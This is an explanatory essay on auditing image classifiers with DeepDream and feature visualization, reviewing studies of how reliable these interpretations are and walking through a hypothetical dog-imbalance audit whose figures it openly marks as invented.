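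In *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, Couteaux, Nempont and colleagues (2019) used measurements rather than a viewer's impression. They studied a network that marks liver tumours in CT scans. Their method maximizes one neuron instead of a whole layer and plots how selected properties change as the image changes. According to the review *Semantic Segmentation of CT Liver Structures*, these properties included the lesion's perimeter, sphericity and distribution of brightness.

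The method works because a step of gradient ascent changes a property only to the extent that the property and the neuron's activation depend on the pixels in similar ways. If $q$ is the property and $a$ the activation, then for a small step $\varepsilon$

$$q(x + \varepsilon\nabla a) \approx q(x) + \varepsilon\,\nabla q \cdot \nabla a$$

A steadily rising curve suggests that the neuron is sensitive to the property, while a flat curve suggests that it is not. Couteaux and colleagues tested this interpretation in a controlled experiment before applying the method to tumours.

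Curves let researchers compare two networks without anyone having to interpret a strange picture, but they can mislead when properties change together. Suppose that a neuron responds only to a lesion's area, and that gradient ascent enlarges a round lesion from a radius of 10 pixels to 12. The area would grow by 44% and the perimeter by 20%, so the perimeter curve would rise even though the neuron doesn't respond to perimeter. Sphericity would stay constant, so a set of curves can at least help to separate size from shape.

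Class counts do not show such properties. A scan collection may have equal numbers of healthy and diseased livers while nearly all of its tumours are dark and round. The curves could show that a network depends on darkness, but they cover only the properties that someone has chosen to measure. A metal token in the corner of a scan would not affect any of the lesion measurements, so finding it would still require a person to look at the image, or a search like the one Neuhaus and colleagues carried out.

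### Social associations in CLIP

Heatmaps and amplified photographs work best for things that occupy one part of an image, such as a feeder or a patch of water. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may fail for signals like gender or race, which do not occupy a separate region. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) looked for associations with such signals by optimizing whole images towards a text prompt.

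CLIP matches images with captions by turning both into vectors, using one network for images and another for text. Kazemi and colleagues started with random noise and searched for the image $x$ whose vector best matched that of a prompt $p$. With the constraints written as penalties, the objective is

$$\max_x\; \cos\bigl(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\bigr) - \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \beta\|x\|_1$$

$V$ and $T$ are the image and text networks, and $A$ is a random change of position, size and colour, sometimes with added noise. The last two terms favour smooth images with small pixel values. The procedure raises the resolution in stages from 64 to 224 pixels, much like DeepDream's octaves, but it optimizes towards a fixed text target, so it is not DeepDream. Kazemi and colleagues call it inversion, although it does not reconstruct a photograph.

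A second CLIP model classified each of the 100 images generated per prompt as showing a man or a woman. For "A successful student in university", 98 showed men. All the images for a nurse, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife showed women, while at least 97 of 100 showed men for a firefighter, a construction worker and a mechanic. When the prompt specified a gender, nearly all the images matched it, so the optimization could produce both.

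The results for status are harder to interpret because men made up 96 of the 100 images for a person with a high-paying job, but also 97 for a person with a low-paying job and 96 for a thief. The model may produce mostly men unless the prompt suggests a typically female occupation. The published counts include no neutral prompt, such as "a person", to serve as a baseline.

These figures also don't estimate the share of men in the training data. Suppose that the best image of a male student matched the prompt with a similarity of 0.31 and the best image of a female student with 0.30. Gradient ascent could then produce men nearly every time, because it maximizes similarity and doesn't sample images in proportion to how common they are. Human judges would also have been a better check than the classifier, which is itself a CLIP model and could share the same stereotypes. For example, it could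 classify an image as a woman because of a nurse's uniform.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence about the training data, because it compares models with the same architecture and different training sets. Kazemi and colleagues used celebrities' names as prompts and counted the images that an automatic safety checker flagged as sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable. One model was OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training set is secret. The other two trained on LAION-2B and LAION-400M, large collections of captioned images from the web. Averaging their counts by gender gives these shares:

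| Training set | Images flagged, five female celebrities | Images flagged, four male celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 66% | 14% |
| LAION-2B | 17% | 11% |
| LAION-400M | 37% | 11% |

The share of flagged images hardly depends on the training set for men but varies almost fourfold for women. If the flags came only from the optimization or the checker, they should have varied much less between models. The averages cover only nine names, and individual results sometimes showed the opposite pattern. For one actor, OpenAI's model had the fewest flagged images of the three.

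Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's training set probably contains a considerable amount of explicit material. But the checker looks less reliable in some of their other results. It flagged all three images they tested for the prompt "A beautiful landscape". None of the 20 words closest to this prompt in CLIP's vector space was offensive, but several of the words closest to the optimized image were. The ascent had apparently produced an image that matched the prompt's vector but was also near unrelated and offensive words, much as a network can give an adversarial example a label that the image doesn't resemble.

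Kazemi and colleagues also caution that associations found by generating images may not affect CLIP's ordinary uses, such as sorting photographs. Counting the images in each class could not have detected these associations, because CLIP trains on captions and has no fixed list of classes. Outsiders can't count the captions used to train OpenAI's model either. They can check LAION-400M more directly, and an earlier audit that Kazemi and colleagues cite found explicit images in it.

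## Testing what a dream appears to show

An auditor who can't count the training images has to rely on how people interpret an optimized image. Since 2020, several groups have measured how reliable these interpretations are. Nearly all tested single-channel visualizations or other explanation tools instead of DeepDream, so their results apply to dreams only indirectly.

### Predicting activations from optimized images

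*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimized images help people predict what excites a channel of GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one with a very high activation for the channel and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation. The participant also saw nine reference images of what excites the channel most and nine of what excites it least. The reference images were either optimized with the method of *Feature Visualization* or were other photographs.

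Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

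Optimized images therefore carry information about a channel, but photographs carry more. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. The researchers reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, as an auditor does. A more serious limitation is that they took the two test photographs from opposite extremes, to measure the best performance people could reach. Ordinary photographs would probably be harder to tell apart.

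Supporters of optimized images could still argue that photographs show what accompanies a feature, whereas optimization isolates what causes it to activate. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 online participants in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

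| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimized images | about 68% |
| Photographs, or other kinds of reference | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Optimized images helped, but no more than photographs did. A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

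A dream gives a viewer less evidence than either group's reference images did. It mixes the contributions of many channels, and it has no counterpart to the images that activate a channel least, which three participants in the first study singled out as important to their decisions. But an auditor who has the network can cover part of a photograph and measure the change instead of guessing it.

Defenders of optimized images can fairly reply that both studies used the same 2017 method and that better ones exist. In a study with 58 participants, for example, Görgün and colleagues found that their 2025 method produced images that were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. Photographs can also only show features that occur in the collection someone searches. And what a set of photographs has in common can be hard to see, as with the diagonal strokes that Szokalski and Modrzejewski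 found.

How easily people can interpret a feature also depends on the network. Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this for six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants predicted where a feature would respond in a new image or described what it represents. Features of four general-purpose models, including CLIP, were harder to interpret than those of similar-sized networks trained on labeled images. Interpretability did not correlate with results on any benchmark they examined, so better performance does not explain the gap. Success in interpreting GoogLeNet's features is therefore weak evidence that people can interpret those of the networks now in common use.

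### How the network processes an optimized image

A person might read an optimized image correctly and still learn little about photographs, if the network processes the two differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared them in GoogLeNet. They made visualizations for the class scores, where everyone knows what each unit should respond to, and recorded the activations that these images produced in every earlier layer. They then computed how well the activations correlated with those from photographs of the same class, and put the result on a scale:

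$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{visualization, same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The last three correlations are between photographs. A score of 1 means that a visualization of "cat" resembles photographs of cats as much as the photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of aeroplanes do. If the correlations were 0.32 for the visualization, 0.30 for photographs of different classes and 0.50 for photographs of one class, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

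The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in low-level details, but not that it should differ in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

That conclusion is somewhat too broad, because the test covered only class scores. Borowski and colleagues tested channels inside the network and found that visualizations helped people predict the channels' responses to photographs, so the two kinds of image must have something in common there. But the class-score result does mean that a recognizable dog in an optimized image may activate its target through different processing in the network than a photograph of a dog does.

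DeepDream's default layer, 4c, lies in the part of the network where the scores were near 0. A dream might score higher than a visualization from noise, because it begins as a photograph and changes only by a limited amount. An auditor could test this by cutting the dogs' faces out of finished dreams and comparing their activations below 4c with those of real dogs' faces and of unrelated objects. Failing such a check would be a good reason to distrust an image, though Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing it would not prove the image trustworthy.

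They also show that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its outputs on ordinary photographs, so they advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualizations of a network that another party trained. They did not test dreams, but dreams depend on the same gradients, and an auditor has no reason to assume that dreams can't be manipulated in the same way.

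### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect visualization reveals only where a unit's activation is highest. A unit with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show how little that settles:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

The unit's activation is highest, at 1, when both inputs are 1, and lowest, at 0, when both are 0, whatever the value of $w$. For the input (1, 0), however, the activation is $w$, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. Someone who knows only the best and worst inputs and their activations can do no better than guess 0.5 for (1, 0).

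Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's lowest and highest activations is not enough to guarantee accurate predictions of its response to other images. No prediction rule can guarantee a worst-case error below half the range between those two values, or even guarantee to tell which of them a new image's activation will be closer to. Such guarantees require strong prior knowledge, for example that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes.

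This is a statement about guarantees, and it doesn't imply that readings usually fail, since a network trained on photographs is far from an arbitrary function. Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualization a useful tool for analyzing what a network represents. They advise using it to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other evidence, such as photographs that excite the same unit.

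A dream stops well short of any maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the difficulty is much the same. A dream produces a series of images along one path of increasing layer response, and the responses along that path don't determine how the layer responds to a photograph off it.

### Planted shortcuts

Another way to test an explanation tool is to plant a fault in a network and see whether people find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained pairs of networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In one network of each pair, the training images of one class carried a planted signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They confirmed that the network relied on the signal with a score,

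$$P\bigl[f(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

A network counted as dependent on the signal if adding it to an image the network had put in another class moved that image into class $j$ with a probability above 0.85. It counted as normal if that probability was below 0.1.

They then tried three kinds of tool: heatmaps, scores for concepts that the user names, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. The tools could confirm a visible signal that the user already suspected, but could not reliably reveal one that the user had not thought of. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the user knew about it. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in normal networks that did not use it.

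In a separate study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants gave a network with a planted shortcut a median rating of 4 when they had no explanation and 3 with each of the tools, so none of the tools led them to reject it conclusively. After a warning, only users of the concept tool conclusively rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

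DeepDream was not among the tools. One possible advantage of it is that nobody has to name a concept in advance. But a blurred background has no recognizable shape, so a viewer could easily miss it in a dream. A dream from a middle layer also couldn't connect a hospital tag to a diagnosis, because it doesn't use the class scores.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people get out of them. For each kind of planted signal, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it on simple artificial images. They then trained a separate program to identify which kind of network had produced a given explanation. With a planted stripe, the program was right 83% of the time from heatmaps and 88% from influential training images, when tested on networks that weren't used to train it. Guessing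 would give 50%, so the explanations did contain evidence of the shortcut, though often in a form people can't see.

A program might likewise learn to distinguish the dreams of networks trained on balanced data from those of networks trained on imbalanced data, even where a viewer notices no difference. It would need dreams from many networks with deliberately varied training data, which an outsider seldom has.

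Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, come closest to testing a method like DeepDream. They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 that made it mislabel images. A picture of a smiley face made the network label any image "bullfrog", and a real fork made it label the image "cicada". They first tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a trigger, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it.

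Casper and colleagues then tested seven earlier methods that synthesize an image without access to any example of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization, but the best on average was a different method, which optimizes a patch through an image generator. They conclude that synthesis achieves more than heatmaps with less information, but still has much room for improvement.

They preferred synthesis because a method that only analyzes existing photographs can't reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from them, which is a good argument for DeepDream too. But the fork example also shows that an association reveals little about what share of the training images produced it. To plant the association, they changed the labels of about one training image in 1,500, or about 850 photographs in the ImageNet challenge set. That was enough to make the network label nearly a third of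 test images with forks "cicada". Planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

### Making and labeling the dreams

These results support using dreams to raise a suspicion and other tests to confirm or reject it. Suppose an auditor suspects that a GoogLeNet's training set overemphasizes dogs. **The numbers in the following audit are invented** unless a sentence names their source.

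Before making any dreams, the auditor writes down what will count as a dog motif and fixes the layer, octaves and number of steps. This prevents the auditor from adjusting the settings until dogs appear. The auditor then chooses 200 photographs without dogs, of varied subjects such as skies, kitchens, streets and woods, and makes one dream from each at layer 4c. This gives much stronger evidence than making 20 dreams from each of ten photographs, where a single rock that happens to look like a dog would count 20 times.

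Some of the photographs are run again with other layers and random seeds. The seed determines the random shifts and, for runs that start from noise, the start image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski used five seeds for every feature in their image generator. Some features gave the same subject across seeds, such as a human figure, though under one setting even that feature gave plain images that resembled the start image. One channel gave butterfly shapes under one setting and noise that changed with the seed under others. A motif that depends on the seed, or that was already in the start image, shouldn't count as a finding about the network.

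The people who label the dreams should not know which network made them or what the auditor suspects. They receive the dreams in random order, mixed with dreams from other networks and with untouched photographs. For each picture, they first write down everything they recognize, then tick items on a list that includes dogs, wheels, tools and buildings. The untouched photographs show how often the labelers report dogs where there are none.

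Two people label every picture, and the auditor corrects their agreement for chance with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which the labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each labeler reports dogs in 45% of the dreams, they would agree by chance on a share of 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. If they actually agree on 90% of the dreams, kappa is 0.395/0.495, or about 0.8. In the study with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues found much lower agreement between participants, with kappas of at most 0.40, though their task was harder than spotting a dog.

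### Comparing the network with controls

The auditor runs the same 200 photographs, with the same settings, through two other networks of the same architecture. One still has the arbitrary weights from before training. The other learned from photographs of scenes. After the labelers have finished, the auditor counts the pictures in which both of them saw a dog:

| Source of the pictures | With a dog motif, out of 200 |
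|---|---|
| Network under audit | 90 |
| Network trained on scenes | 4 |
| Untrained network | 0 |
| Untouched photographs | 1 |

Dogs appear in 45% of the audited network's dreams and 2% of the scene network's. The difference of 43 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance in the choice of photographs can't explain it.

The result from the untrained network makes it unlikely that the dogs come from DeepDream, the architecture or the labelers' imagination. But this control is easy to pass, since arbitrary weights will probably produce only texture. The scene network is a more demanding control because it also has trained detectors and produces recognizable motifs. The four dogs in its images aren't necessarily mistakes, since Bau and colleagues found a channel for horses and dogs in a network trained on scenes.

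The auditor can now say that the dogs come from what this network learned, but not yet that its training set was imbalanced, because the two sets of photographs and labels differ in almost every respect.

### Finding photographs that excite the same features

The labelers' word for a motif may not be the right name for what the network detects. To check, the auditor lists the 20 channels most active where the labelers marked dogs, then repeats some of the dreams without those channels to confirm that they affect the motif.

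The auditor then sorts a large collection of photographs by each channel's activation. The collection needs a wide range of subjects, because a collection made up mostly of pets would return dogs for almost any furry texture. The auditor should examine photographs with moderate activations as well as those with the highest, which show only an extreme. Suppose dogs dominate the results for 14 of the channels, fur or other animals dominate for four, and the other two have no common subject. "Dog" is then a fair name for most of what the dreams show. If the results had been full of rugs and fur coats, the auditor would have had to call the motif fur.

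The auditor can also test directly what causes the activation by covering the dog's head in some of these photographs and an equally large area elsewhere in others, then comparing how far the activation falls. A much larger drop when the head is covered confirms that the channel responds to the dog and not to a lawn or a lead.

The auditor picked the 20 channels for being active on the dogs, so the 14 dog channels among them cannot be used to estimate the share of dog channels in the whole layer. Measuring that share would require testing all 512 channels. Even a high share would not show whether it came from many images of dogs or from many labels for them.

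### Retraining with merged labels and with fewer images

To separate these two causes, an auditor has to train the network again on altered data. Adebayo and colleagues' paired networks are a good example to follow, because the networks in each pair differ only in the planted signal. The auditor needs four training sets. The first is the original, which has about 150,000 dog images under 120 labels. The second gives all these images the single label "dog". The third keeps the 120 labels but only a random tenth of the dog images, about 125 per label. The fourth combines both changes.

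Training starts from random weights, so the auditor trains three networks on each set, makes 200 dreams with each of them and has new labelers count the dogs:

| Training set | Dogs' share of images | Dog labels | Dreams with dogs, out of 200 (three networks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 120 | 84, 90, 96 | 90 |
| Merged labels | 12% | 1 | 28, 33, 41 | 34 |
| Fewer images | 1.3% | 120 | 66, 74, 85 | 75 |
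| Both changes | 1.3% | 1 | 7, 10, 13 | 10 |

The three networks trained on the original set reproduce the motif at about the same rate as the audited network. If they did not, the other rows would be hard to interpret, because the auditor's training method might itself have changed the dreams.

Merging the breed labels lowers the number of dreams with dogs by 56 when all the images are present (90 − 34) and by 65 when most are missing (75 − 10), or about 60 on average. Removing images lowers it by 15 with the breed labels (90 − 75) and by 24 without them (34 − 10), or about 20 on average. With these numbers, the motif would depend mainly on how many kinds of dog the network had to distinguish. The number of images would matter less, and its effect is uncertain when the breed labels are kept, because the counts for the first and third sets overlap.

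The best remedy depends on which cause is larger. Adding a million photographs of household objects would reduce the dogs' share of the images but would not change the 120 labels, so it would probably change the dreams only a little. If the results had been reversed, with 80 dreams after merging and 25 after removing images, adding more photographs of other things would have been a sensible remedy.

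Both changes have side effects that need their own controls. Deleting 135,000 images shortens each pass through the data, so all the networks should receive the same number of weight updates. Deleting the same number of images from other classes would show how much of the drop comes from having a smaller data set. Merging labels leaves 881 classes instead of 1,000, which might alter the features whichever labels were merged. Merging 120 unrelated classes and leaving the dog labels unchanged would show how much of the drop comes from having fewer classes.

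A simpler experiment would remove every image under the 120 dog labels. This would test whether those images are necessary for the motif, but it would reduce the number of images and the number of labels together, so it couldn't separate their effects. Some dog-like heads would also remain, because the challenge set has ten other canine classes (130 in total) and dogs may appear in photographs with other labels.

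All of this requires the training set or one much like it. An auditor who has only the weights must stop at the previous step and ask the developers.

### Checking whether the network makes more errors

None of these steps shows that the emphasis on dogs is harmful. A network can have many features for dogs and still recognize everything else as well as it would have without them. Those features also make the network useful to people who want to identify breeds.

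The auditor therefore needs to count wrong answers on photographs the network has not trained on. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, or 44,000 for the 880 classes without dogs. Suppose the original networks label 69.8% of these correctly and the networks with merged labels 70.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the difference is no sign that the breed labels made the network worse at classifying images without dogs. The auditor also counts how many of the 44,000 receive a dog label. If the original networks give 310 of them a dog label and the merged ones 290, the dreams full of dogs do not reflect a tendency to mislabel these photographs as dogs.

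An average can hide errors that matter for a particular use. Suppose a conservation group wants to count foxes with automatic cameras. The auditor collects 500 night-time photographs of foxes, and the original network labels 45 of them as dogs, compared with 15 for the network with merged labels. The breed labels would then be making the group's count less accurate, and merging them would be a reasonable fix. A network could confuse foxes with dogs even if its dreams had never contained a dog, so the auditor should run the test whatever the dreams look like.
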